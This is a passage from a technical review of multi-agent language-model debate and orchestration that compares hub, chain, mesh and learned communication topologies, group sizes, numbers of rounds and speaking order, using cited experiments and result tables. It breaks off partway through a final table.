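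The equation did worse on newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on web browsing. The equation predicted that the hybrid would win with all three, but it never did. The hub and decentralised debate tied at 48% with GPT-5.2. Debate won by 50% to 44% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the hub won by 48% to 40% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Debate's advantage in web browsing may therefore depend on the model as well as the task.

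### Where to put the strongest model

Li and colleagues tested the obvious idea that a group's best agent should go at the centre. They ran a hub-and-spoke debate on the harmlessness labelling task with one GPT-3.5 agent and five Mistral 7B agents, all of which voted at the end. A vote on the agents' first answers scored 64.0%. Debate raised this to 67.0% with GPT-3.5 at the centre and to 65.8% with GPT-3.5 at the edge.

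The Mistral agents' accuracy shows how the difference arose. It rose sharply at the first update when GPT-3.5 was at the centre. When GPT-3.5 was at the edge, its answer reached most of them one update later, through the central agent, and Li and colleagues suggest that some information was lost on the way.

Delay alone could account for much of the 1.2-point gap. The scores are averages over the whole debate, so a group that improves one update later scores lower even if it ends at the same level. For example, if the strong agent's help adds four points once it arrives, receiving it one update late in a four-update debate would lower the average by one point. The gap is also small for a test on 100 examples, where each example is worth a full point.

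The experiment doesn't compare the hub arrangement with a fully connected group or with GPT-3.5 working alone. In a fully connected group, GPT-3.5's answers would also have reached every agent at the first update, so the advantage might come from being widely read rather than from the hub arrangement. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a single GPT-3.5 agent scored about 66% on this task, only a point below the group that had it at the centre.

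Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern on web browsing. They paired a strong and a weak model from each company and tried both ways of dividing the roles.

| Models | Strong hub, weak sub-agents | Weak hub, strong sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

The differences are small for 100 tasks, but they are all in the same direction. The most likely explanation is that the hubs had different jobs. In the labelling debate, a strong hub knows the answer better than the other agents and can pass it on. In web browsing, the sub-agents do the searching, so even a strong orchestrator can't use a page they failed to find, and a mediocre one can still pass on a good result. Mixed groups without a hub also did better, scoring between 37% and 56%.

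Coordination may also be difficult for strong models. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failures in four kinds of system, including research and coding systems. They traced most failures to the orchestrator and only 32.4% to the agents that carried out its instructions. This doesn't prove the systems would have done better without an orchestrator, because the orchestrator also made most of the important decisions.

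To study why orchestrators fail, they gave each one seven other agents to direct and up to 20 steps, and measured how uncertain it was about which to call next. Their measure, entropy, is 0 when the orchestrator is sure and about 2.8 bits when it considers all seven equally suitable. They model entropy at time t as

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀.

The first term represents the search for the right agent, which swings between options and settles as the task nears completion. The second grows as old messages accumulate in the orchestrator's context, and β measures how badly this buildup affects the orchestrator. H₀ is the uncertainty that remains regardless of either term. The paper reports that models built for long reasoning often did well on isolated tasks but failed as orchestrators, because the accumulating text left them too little room in the context.

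The equation fits the measured curves, but this only modestly supports the explanation. The equation's form comes from physics, and its six adjustable parameters let it fit many different curves over 20 steps. It is easier to establish that a hub has less room for reasoning, because it has to read every other agent's messages. In the earlier example with a 2,000-token window, the hub had about half as much room as the agents around it.

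### Hub, chain, tree and full mesh on the same questions

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, posted in May 2026, compares a hub with three other arrangements and with no communication. The group had 20 agents, made by giving each of four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4) five different prompts. The tree arrangement used 15 of them. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, academic knowledge, school math and a mixture of hard reasoning tasks.

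The hub in this comparison did much less than an orchestrator. The other 19 agents answered independently. The hub read all 19 answers and gave its own, and then all 20 agents voted. No other agent read the hub's answer, so it could change the result only when the vote was close.

In the table, accuracy is the average over the five benchmarks. "Added correlation" is the estimated increase in the correlation between two agents' errors, multiplied by 100. The last two columns compare each agent's answers with those it gave in a separate run without communication. One column gives the share of right answers that became wrong on TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions, and the other gives the share of wrong answers that became right on GSM8K, the math test.

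| Arrangement | Accuracy | Added correlation | Right to wrong, TruthfulQA | Wrong to right, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 62.4% | 0 | reference | reference |
| Hub | 63.0% | 1.15 | 23.1% | 24.9% |
| Tree | 61.8% | 6.76 | 30.5% | 43.7% |
| Full mesh | 65.0% | 11.76 | 25.6% | 54.7% |
| Chain | 63.8% | 17.87 | 31.7% | 54.5% |

A full mesh was the most accurate, two points ahead of the hub. The hub beat a plain vote without communication by only 0.6 points, or about nine of the 1,479 group answers (each group answered roughly 500 questions three times). The hub had only one of the 20 votes, so it could hardly have made a larger difference.

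The hub's row is more useful as a measure of noise. On TruthfulQA, 23.1% of right answers became wrong even though 19 of the 20 agents had read nothing from the others. The hub is only 5% of the group, so most of these changes must have come from agents giving different answers by chance when asked again. The 25.6% for a full mesh is therefore only 2.5 points above the rate with almost no exchange, while the chain is 8.6 points above it.

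In the same comparison on GSM8K, reading other agents' work corrected many mistakes and caused almost no extra ones. About a quarter of wrong answers became right in the hub arrangement, again mostly by chance, but more than half did in the mesh and the chain. About 6% of right answers became wrong in each of the three arrangements.

The hub arrangement had low correlation because the other 19 agents couldn't talk to each other, which kept their errors separate. A group of 20 agents has 190 pairs, and only 19 of them include the hub. If communication affected only those 19 pairs, an average increase of 1.15 across all pairs would mean an increase of about 11.5 in each of the 19, almost exactly the effect of a full mesh. The hub agent itself was no more independent than an ordinary debater.

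*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* describes the hub's answer as typically dominating the vote, but the voting rules give it the same weight as any other. The comparison therefore can't show how well the hub would do as an orchestrator, whose answer is the final decision. Choi and colleagues' centralised debates, in which one agent combined the others' responses, scored below a single agent.

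### When the hub passes on a mistake

A hub can spread errors through the group when the other agents read what it writes. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked a single false claim through groups with different topologies and recorded the share of agents that repeated it or relied on it. By the end, the claim had reached every agent in the hub group and 98.2% of agents in the decentralised group. It reached 92.0% in a layered group, where each stage passes its work to the next, and 82.3% in a layered group with some sideways connections.

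They describe the spread with two numbers. At each round, an agent that reads the claim from one neighbour adopts it with probability β, and an agent that already holds it drops it with probability δ. If an agent that does not yet hold the claim reads k neighbours that do, it adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)^k.

The best fit was β = 0.67 and δ = 0 for the hub arrangement, and β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for the decentralised one. A single message from a hub was therefore more persuasive than one from a peer. In the decentralised group, an agent had to read messages from three peers that held the claim before its chance of adopting it (75%) exceeded the 67% chance after one message from the hub.

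How far the mistake spreads also depends heavily on where it begins. For six agents, these values give the following expected shares of the group holding the claim, including the agent that started with it.

| Where the claim starts | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| At the hub | 73% | 91% |
| At one of the other agents around a hub | 28% | 61% |
| Anywhere in a fully connected group | 47% | 80% |

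The central agent's mistakes spread faster than mistakes do in a fully connected group, while other agents' mistakes spread more slowly. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference when they replaced agents' answers with biased ones. Replacing the central agent's answer affected the other decisions more than replacing the answer of an agent at the edge.

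If no agent ever rejects the claim (δ is zero), the slower start only delays the spread. In the model, the claim eventually reaches every agent in a connected group from any starting point, and the reproduction factor described earlier can't help in choosing a topology because nothing stops the spread. A hub that checked what it received would have a low chance of adopting claims from others (β) or a high chance of dropping them (δ). Xie and colleagues fit one β and one δ to all the agents in a group, so they can't measure the hub's judgement separately, but the hub clearly failed to stop any claim that reached every agent.

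This explains how a hub can contain errors in one experiment and spread them in another. The orchestrators studied by Kim and colleagues compared the work of several sub-agents, and a contradiction between two of them was a sign that something was wrong. A hub has no such sign when a false claim enters at one point and contradicts nothing. The hub then passes the claim on, giving it more authority than it had before.

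### When a hub helps and when it harms

The first condition is that the task has parts that agents can work on separately. The hub then contributes a view of all the parts together, which no other agent has. Financial analysis meets this condition, but Minecraft crafting doesn't. Most benchmark questions don't either, because every agent attempts the whole question and the hub has no parts to combine.

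A hub that makes the final decision can correct wrong majorities but can also overturn right ones, the same trade-off as in debate. If the other agents' majority is right in a share v of cases, the hub improves accuracy only if it corrects wrong majorities at more than v/(1 − v) times the rate at which it overturns right ones. This threshold is 1.5 times when v is 60% and 19 times when v is 95%. On easy questions, where v is high, a hub running the same model as the other agents is unlikely to meet it, so a plain vote is safer.

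A hub is more likely to meet this standard if it can check answers against something other than its own opinion. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, groups whose agents checked each other's work, with or without a hub, reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. The largest reduction, 31.4%, came in financial analysis, where the results were easily verified numbers in a standard form.

Whether the other agents should read the hub's answers depends on which kind of error is more likely. If the hub is clearly the strongest agent and everyone is answering the same question, letting the others read its answers spreads good ones quickly, as in the experiment with GPT-3.5 and Mistral. If the hub is no better than the rest, it can read their answers without sending its own back before the vote, so that its answer affects only one vote, whether right or wrong. When the hub mainly hands out work,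 the stronger model is probably more useful as one of the agents doing that work, and those agents need to keep their reports to the hub short so that its context doesn't fill up before the task is finished.

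## How many agents and how many rounds

With or without a hub, a designer has to decide how many agents to run and how often they revise. A designer limited to eight answers could run four agents with one update each or two agents with three updates each. If every agent reads only the others' latest answers, the four agents read 12 messages in total and the two agents read 6. If agents keep the full transcript, the two agents read 2 messages in the first update, 4 in the second and 6 in the third, which also totals 12.

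The two plans can therefore use about the same amount of compute, but four agents give four independent first answers and four final votes, while two agents give only two of each, however long they talk. A vote between two agents can't settle a disagreement. Most experiments support adding agents, up to somewhere between four and ten. Updates after the first usually add little, except on a few hard tasks.

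### Agents and rounds varied separately

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. They varied the number of agents and rounds separately and compared debate with three other ways of using computation. The table shows the best result for each method within about 20 times the computation needed for a single answer.

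| Method | Best setting | Answers written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | – | 1 | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 1 update | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

The fourth method, self-refinement, has one agent revise its own answer repeatedly. It scored below the single answer despite costing more.

Debate improved as the group grew to four agents and got worse beyond that. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more. In further tests with an 8-billion-parameter model and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, extra rounds sometimes helped, but the best debate always had two rounds (the first answers and one update).

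All the methods except self-refinement clearly beat a single answer, but their order is less certain. Debate leads self-consistency by 13 questions out of 1,000, or 1.3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The comparison is somewhat more precise than the separate scores because both methods answered the same questions. Debate and mixture-of-agents also have two settings to adjust, while self-consistency has only one, so they had more chances to get a high best score by luck.

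Wunderlich and colleagues estimated the computing time that debate requires. With their formulas and hardware, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one, because a chip can process a whole prompt at once but has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token it writes.

In the earlier example of six agents and two updates, the fully connected debate used as many tokens as 58 single answers, but by this measure it takes only as long as about 23. Switching to a ring saves 41% of the tokens but only 12% of the time. These times are based on hardware that handles 16 requests together. If it handled more, the gap between the time to read a token and the time to write one would shrink.

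### Mixture-of-agents

Mixture-of-agents arranges its answers in layers. In the first layer, several agents, called proposers, answer independently. In each middle layer, the proposers read all the answers from the previous layer and write new ones. In the last layer, a single aggregator reads the latest answers and writes the final one. Five proposers and four layers therefore produce 15 proposals and one final answer.

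A middle layer in mixture-of-agents is almost the same as an update in a fully connected debate. The main difference is what stays in the agents' context. In the debates that Wunderlich and colleagues ran, agents kept earlier exchanges, so they had more to read each round. In mixture-of-agents, they read only the previous layer's answers, so adding layers doesn't lengthen the prompt. A debate that discarded old answers would have the same advantage, so part of the gap between the two methods may come from keeping old answers rather than from debate itself.

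The method is most efficient in its smaller versions. Three proposers and an aggregator scored 70.1%, matching the best debate result while generating four answers instead of eight. The most efficient settings usually had one more proposer than layers. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency when the available compute is less than about three times that of a single answer, which is too little to run this structure.

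They also replaced some of the agents with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 52.9% with small proposers and a large aggregator, but only to 69.6% with large proposers and a small aggregator. This fits Kim and colleagues' web-browsing result, where strong sub-agents mattered more than a strong hub.

It also shows that adding weak agents can hurt performance. Three large proposers and two small ones in four layers scored 67.5%, less than three large proposers alone in two layers. No arrangement of the small model reached 53%, while a single answer from the large one scored 64.3% and cost less than the biggest of those arrangements. Compressing the models to save memory may have hurt the small one more, but using a better model was clearly more cost-effective here than adding agents.

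### Harder questions gain more

Wunderlich and colleagues measured difficulty by having the model answer each question 20 times. They called a question easy if the model got it right more than 75% of the time, hard if less than 25%, and medium otherwise. The table averages over all methods and settings at each cost level.

| Cost relative to a single answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
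| 1 | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1–5 times | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 times | 95.4% | 60.4% | 14.7% |
| 10–15 times | 96.0% | 62.1% | 14.2% |
| 15–20 times | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |

Accuracy rose by 9.0 points on hard questions and 2.2 on easy ones. In every column, more than half of the gain came within five times the computation of a single answer. The mix of methods differs between rows, so the later changes may reflect that mix as well as the amount of computation. With the most computation, the model still got more than four in five hard questions wrong.

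### What each extra agent adds

Two other experiments give scores for each group size. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) had agents debate 500 questions each from MATH and MathVista. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used logic and geometry tasks from BBH, with one update. The bottom row gives self-consistency scores, which used five samples in the first two columns. All figures are percentages.

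| Agents | MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Logic, Qwen2.5-7B | Geometry, Qwen2.5-7B | Logic, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Geometry, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4 | 66.6 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 55.8 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 53.4 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 61.6 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| 6 | 56.6 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 62.0 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
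| 8 | – | – | 67.6 | 64.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |
| 10 | – | – | 70.4 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 65.2 |
| Self-consistency | 56.8 | 67.0 | 60.2 | 64.0 | 86.8 | 74.0 |

Accuracy rises with the number of agents in every column, but unevenly in the first two. On MATH, six agents answered 16 more of the 500 questions correctly than two agents did, with a dip at four. On MathVista, five agents did slightly worse than two, and the whole improvement came with the sixth.

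The bottom row shows why scores that rise with group size are weak evidence for debate. Five debaters got one more question right than a vote on five independent answers on MATH, and three fewer on MathVista. This fits the comparisons of debate with voting, which suggest that larger groups do better mainly because they have more votes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained to reason at length, improved steadily as agents were added, yet ten debaters scored 9 to 11 points below self-consistency. Only Qwen2.5-7B on the logic task clearly gained from debating.

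Wu and colleagues compared the effects of agents and rounds in a single regression, using logic puzzles. The coefficient was 0.066 for the number of agents (standard error 0.014) and 0.019 for the depth of the debate (standard error 0.015). The coefficient for depth is too small to distinguish from zero.

Results on legal questions are similar. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents an article of the Japanese Civil Code and asked whether a statement followed from it. They ran Qwen3-8B with two to five agents and one to five rounds. Accuracy rose modestly with more agents (averaged over the number of rounds) and fell with more rounds (averaged over the number of agents). Each of the three yearly test sets had only 73 to 109 questions, so the direction of each trend is more informative than its size.

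If the agents' errors were independent, accuracy would keep rising up to much larger group sizes. For example, if a question has two possible answers and each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right 65% of the time with three agents, 73% with nine and 85% with 25. Most measured accuracy curves flatten much earlier, as we'd expect when copies of a model share their mistakes.

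*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes this flattening with a scaling law for effective team size, the number of independent agents that a group is equivalent to. The effect is named after the engineer Max Ringelmann, who found that people pulled less hard on a rope together than alone. Under the law, three to five agents are enough when a single agent is usually right, and returns fall off at about ten agents on harder tasks. A designer can fit the curve from a small trial with two, three and five agents before running a larger group.

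The same work compares debate with self-correction, in which each agent reconsiders its own answer without reading anyone else's. On a difficult set of math problems where a single agent was right about 10% of the time, self-correction gained 18.2 points and debate gained 16.4. Debate had no significant advantage in accuracy and used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent. Some of the apparent benefit of discussion may therefore come from a second attempt. This seems to conflict with the poor results of self-refinement on MMLU-Pro, although that test used one agent revising repeatedly rather than a group.

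### Why further rounds add so little

Another round of debate can only change the answers agents have already given, whereas another agent adds an independent answer to the vote. The first update usually brings the agents closer to agreement, so later rounds have less to change. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that accuracy peaks early.

A longer debate also gives agents more chances to settle on a wrong answer. In M3MAD-Bench, accuracy on MATH fell slightly after the first rounds, while accuracy on MathVista stayed roughly level. Li and colleagues examined 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's mistakes. In another 17, the right answer appeared during the debate but wasn't selected at the end. Because they looked only at failures, we can't tell from these figures how often the same kind of discussion corrected a wrong answer.

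A further round can lead agents to abandon a correct answer. In one legal debate, three agents had to decide whether a statement followed from an article of law. The statement was that someone holding real estate as a pledge must pay its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In the first round, all three correctly said that it followed. In the second, one agent objected that the article didn't mention the exception for contracts, the other two agreed, and all three switched to the wrong answer.

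This seems to contradict the earlier finding that unanimous groups almost never change their answers. The likely explanation is that the prompt told agents to critique previous answers, so an agent may invent an objection when there is nothing wrong with them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend ending the debate as soon as the agents agree.

Agents are more likely to be right when they agree, but they can still be wrong. With the mid-sized models tested, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time. Votes were split on about a quarter of the questions, and split votes were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Stopping at agreement would leave some mistakes in place, but it would save money on three quarters of the questions and avoid reversals like the one above.

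Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, offer a formula for the harm done by wrong answers in the context. An agent that reads N wrong answers gives the right one with probability

e^(−αN),

where α measures how easily wrong answers mislead it. With no wrong answers in view, the agent is always right.

The formula counts wrong answers but not right ones. Larger groups have more of both, so the formula predicts that an agent's accuracy after one update falls as the group grows. If each first answer is right 70% of the time and α is 0.3, the predicted accuracy is 78% in a group of three, 67% in a group of five and 45% in a group of ten.

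Tian and colleagues' own experiments don't follow this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B benefited from increasing the group from three agents to ten with one update, and from extending the debate from two rounds to ten with three agents. DeepSeek-Math-7B gave uneven results with more agents and got worse with more rounds. A rule based on the share of wrong answers would fit Qwen's results better and would agree with the test in which agents followed the majority of their reference answers.

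When the number of answers was fixed at six, the better design also depended on the model. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.8% when three agents debated with one update and 83.6% with a vote on six independent answers. On the same questions, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 81.2% with debate and 88.8% with the vote.

Tian and colleagues propose hiding suspect answers before each update. In one version, an agent judges each answer and removes those it considers wrong. In the other, the program keeps only the answer whose text was most predictable to the model, a sign of confidence. Keeping one answer cut token use by about 30% in most cases. It also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH by 9 points over ordinary debate, though accuracy was still slightly lower than with a vote on six answers.

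### When later rounds help

The strongest case for longer debates comes from optimisation modelling, turning a written problem into a mathematical program that a computer can solve. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) paired a team running on GPT-4o with another running on DeepSeek-V3. Each team wrote a program, ran it through a solver, then received the other's program and result. The teams revised until their results matched or they reached a limit of three updates. They could also consult a memory of previously solved problems.

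On IndustryOR, a set of difficult industrial problems, accuracy rose from 71% after one update to 74% after three. Accuracy on easier sets fluctuated or fell, in one case from 93.4% to 92.5% between the second and third updates. Lin and colleagues conclude that long debates suit complex tasks but can worsen results on simple ones.

But difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Later updates also failed to help on OPT-Principled, where GPT-4o alone solved only 16% of the problems, compared with 51% on IndustryOR. The gain on IndustryOR is also small, since three points would be three problems in a set of 100.

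The much larger gain reported for the first update probably comes mostly from the memory and the team's working procedure. On a set of complex linear programs, accuracy rose from 54.1% without debate to 79.3% after one update. But plain GPT-4o, without a team or memory, also scored 54.1%, and the GPT-4o team with memory scored 79.3% before any debate. The full system reached 81.1%, so debate probably added about two points.

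One of their examples suggests when additional updates are worthwhile. The task was to buy two brands of paint as cheaply as possible, and the problem didn't say whether a buyer could purchase part of a can. GPT-4o's team assumed whole cans and got a cost of $78.00. DeepSeek's team allowed fractions and got $68.06. The teams swapped positions after the first update and swapped back after the second. They didn't both settle on whole cans, the correct assumption, until the third.

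If the debate had stopped after one or two updates, the teams would still have disagreed. The solver also gave them a concrete result to examine for every proposal. Copies of a model answering a multiple-choice question, by contrast, often agree immediately and get no new information afterwards. Debate should probably continue only while agents disagree, and more rounds probably help most when something outside the debate can test the agents' answers.

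### Who speaks first and what agents read last

The order of answers can matter as much as their number. In Zhang and colleagues' debates, agents updated simultaneously, but each prompt still listed the other agents' answers in some order. Putting the correct answers at the end of the list raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the logic task from 41.2% to 64.0%. Stronger models gained less. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, for example, rose from 87.2% to 90.4%.

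Sorting answers this way requires knowing which are right, so the practical version puts the answer with the most agreement last. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, this raised the score of ten agents on the logic task from 76.0% to 85.2%, still below the 86.8% of a plain vote. Like the majority rules that Choi and colleagues tried, it mainly helps a debate recover accuracy that a plain vote already achieves.

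In sequential debate, the agent that speaks first can have an advantage. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one strong agent with two copies of a weaker model. They tested ten pairs of models on four benchmarks, with about 200 questions from each. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds and then took a majority vote.

The strong model had more influence on the group's answer when it spoke first. On questions where the strong and weak models had given different answers alone and the group adopted one of the two, the group chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last, compared with 62.3% for the strong model alone.

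These two experiments differ in what the order changes. In simultaneous debate, it changes only where existing answers appear in the prompt, and agents seem to give more weight to what they read last. In sequential debate, the order also affects the answers themselves, because earlier speakers may persuade the last agent before it answers.

The results conflict even among sequential debates. Becker and colleagues found that misinformed agents prevailed more often when they spoke last. The direction of the bias may depend on how many rounds follow and how the group reaches its decision. A designer who needs a sequential debate should test more than one speaking order.

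When the strong agent had to speak last, accuracy fell by 2.3 points, and Xu and colleagues recovered 1.6 of those points by prompting it to be less agreeable. When they also made the weak agents more agreeable, the strong agent gained influence but accuracy dropped. The weak agents were evidently contributing something, so simply deferring to the strongest agent wasn't the best arrangement.

### Beyond ten agents

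The largest group in these experiments had 80 agents, but that experiment was closer to a test of one very long prompt than to a debate. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer each of three questions 400 times and selected 40 right and 40 wrong answers. They then added these answers to the prompt one after another and measured how often the group was right after a single update.

The result after all 80 answers depended on whether the right or the wrong ones came last, so the agents weren't simply counting answers. Adding 20 answers on one side to 40 on the other changed accuracy by 50 percentage points, even though the 40 were still a two-to-one majority. An agent's response to a long list of peer answers may therefore depend more on their order than on how many support each side. The same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-3B, but three questions and one update can't show whether large groups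 answer better than small ones.

The other evidence on groups of more than ten agents is no more direct. The 20-agent experiment described earlier varied the connections between agents but not the size of the group, and the simulations with 30 and 32 agents tracked how a single claim spread. None of this work establishes how accuracy changes as a debate grows from ten agents to dozens or hundreds, and most of it does not test the newest reasoning models.

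Because agents share errors, adding more voters probably helps little. At the correlation Kohli measured, 100 agents would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent voters, compared with 2.4 for 32 agents. A larger group is easier to justify when an extra agent can contribute more than another vote.

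## Fixed, random and learned connections

In a ring, each agent reads the same two neighbours at every update, whatever the question and however well those neighbours are doing. A designer could try to improve on this by choosing connections to suit the question and the agents. If one agent is usually right about chemistry, the others should read its answers to chemistry questions. If two agents already agree, a message between them uses tokens and probably changes nothing. Since 2024, researchers have built many programs that choose connections for reasons like these. Some learn the connections from practice questions, and others pick them while the debate runs.

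A fair test compares such a program with the same number of random connections, which are a stronger baseline than they sound. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) points out that random shortcuts shorten the paths between agents. In a ring of eight agents, an agent's answer after two updates can draw on five of the first answers, including its own. If each agent instead reads two random peers, chosen again at each update, the expected number is 6.2.

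### Learning connections from practice questions

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Crap*, introduced AgentPrune, which starts from a graph the designer supplies and learns what to delete. The graph includes connections within a round, where later speakers read earlier ones, and connections from one round to the next. Each connection has a trainable number that acts as the probability of using it. The program draws M graphs from these probabilities, runs the group with each one, and scores the results, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then adjusts the probabilities in the direction

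(1/M) × the sum over the M graphs of (the graph's score) × (the gradient of the log of the graph's probability).

Connections that appear often in successful graphs become more likely. Another term in the training favours simple patterns of connection, which should be harder to disrupt. After training on 5 or 10 questions, the program deletes the lowest-rated connections all at once and uses the remaining graph for the rest of the benchmark.

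G-Designer instead builds a new graph for each task. According to *GoAgent* (2026), it uses a neural network that encodes the agents and the task together and generates connections to suit them. *Graph-GRPO* (2026) notes that most methods of both kinds learn only from whether the final answer was right. On an easy question almost any graph succeeds, so useless connections earn the same reward as useful ones. Five agents have 20 possible one-way connections between rounds, which are hard to rank from ten questions. *Graph-GRPO* tries to make the reward more informative by comparing each graph's result with the average for a group of graphs.

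With five GPT-4 agents in different roles, AgentPrune averaged 89.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the debate method of Du and colleagues and 84.6% for a random graph. But unlike the random graph, AgentPrune had connections between rounds, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of learning. The evidence on cost is clearer. Adding AgentPrune to AutoGen, a framework for running groups of agents, cut the cost of the MMLU test from $7.54 to $6.09, while accuracy went from 82.1% to 82.8%. When the researchers gave an agent a malicious prompt, pruning raised a fully connected group's score from 78.4% to 83.9%.

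Some of the benefit of removing connections may not depend on which ones are removed. In a preliminary test with four GPT-3.5 agents, Zhang and colleagues deleted 10% to 30% of the connections at random, and accuracy on MMLU rose by up to 2.8%.

AgentPrune beat the best version of self-consistency, a voting method, by 4.4 points in the original GPT-4 experiments, but its lead was much smaller in a later test on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured averages of 89.5% for AgentPrune, 89.6% for G-Designer and 88.8% for self-consistency on the same six benchmarks.

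They also deleted random connections from G-Designer's graphs. Most deletions lowered accuracy and a few raised it, so the group needed some connections and could do without others. To find the unneeded ones, they removed one connection at a time, reran the question, and trained another network to predict which connections to keep. Across four graph-designing methods, this raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points and cut token use by 20% to 26%, partly by removing whole agents. Some of the accuracy gains are tiny. AgentPrune's rise on MMLU, from 78.43% to 79.08%, would amount to one question on the 153-question test that Shen and colleagues used.

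### Choosing peers while the debate runs

A learned graph can't know which agent will do well on the next question. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, use what the agents report during the debate instead, and their method needs no training. Five copies of one model answer a question and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. At each update, every agent receives written critiques from two others. PEAR generates many candidate graphs by assigning the agents to different positions in one template, and gives each graph the score

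S = 0.4T − 0.7I − 0.7L.

- T is the share of connections that run from a confident agent (4 or 5) to a less confident one (3 or below) with a different answer.
- I measures how much past influence the critics have had, based on how often other agents accepted their critiques.
- L penalises critics whose own confidence is 1 or 2.

The program then picks a graph at random, favouring high scores. The method is called permutation-equivariant because renaming the agents renames the connections in the same way and changes nothing else.

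In one worked example, only one of five agents initially chose the right option on an accounting question. PEAR had that agent critique the other four, and after one update all five were right. If each agent had instead received critiques from two random peers, the chance of that agent critiquing all four others at once would have been 1 in 16.

PEAR scored 74.8% on average over 24 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 69.0% for random peers, 69.0% for full connection and 67.9% for a ring. It used about as many tokens as random peers. With PEAR, agents that were wrong corrected themselves slightly more often than with random peers (33.9% of updates against 31.8%), and agents that were right switched to a wrong answer slightly less often (9.6% against 11.5%).

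These scores come from 100 or 200 questions per benchmark. On two complete benchmarks, with two models, PEAR led the best fixed topology by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Feng and colleagues did not include random peers in these runs. Their significance tests favour PEAR, but for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the tests use a score of 48.6%, while the table of full results gives 44.2%.

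A limit on answer length may also have helped PEAR. Agents could write at most 512 tokens at a time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 working alone solved only 28.5% of the MATH-500 problems, while the older GPT-4.1-mini solved 73% in experiments by Yoa and colleagues. Many of PEAR's agents may therefore have run out of tokens before finishing. An agent that had finished would tend to be confident and right, which would make confidence an unusually good guide to which agents to read. The gain could be smaller with longer answers.

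A related method, from *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026), rates every possible sender by its past reliability, its confidence, its disagreement with the receiving agent, its relevance to the task and the resources its message would use. Each agent reads messages from its two highest-rated senders. Six GPT-3.5 agents scored 84.3% on 300 GSM8K questions, compared with 80.5% for random peers and 80.1% for a ring. But the method also shortens messages, gives trusted agents more weight in the final vote, and can use a separate verifier to decide whom to trust. A version that chose peers by past trust alone scored 81.8%. Gou and Liu warn that an agent that is right by luck early on may keep gaining influence.

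### Eight agents that each read two peers

In a September 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether such control is worth having. They kept the number of connections fixed and changed only how each agent's two peers were chosen. Every debate had eight identical agents and lasted 13 updates. The agents ran GPT-4o-mini in the main experiment. The table gives the average score over five benchmarks and the scores on the two hardest.

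| How agents get their two peers | Average accuracy | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 76.3% | 63.3% | 40.7% | 57,250 |
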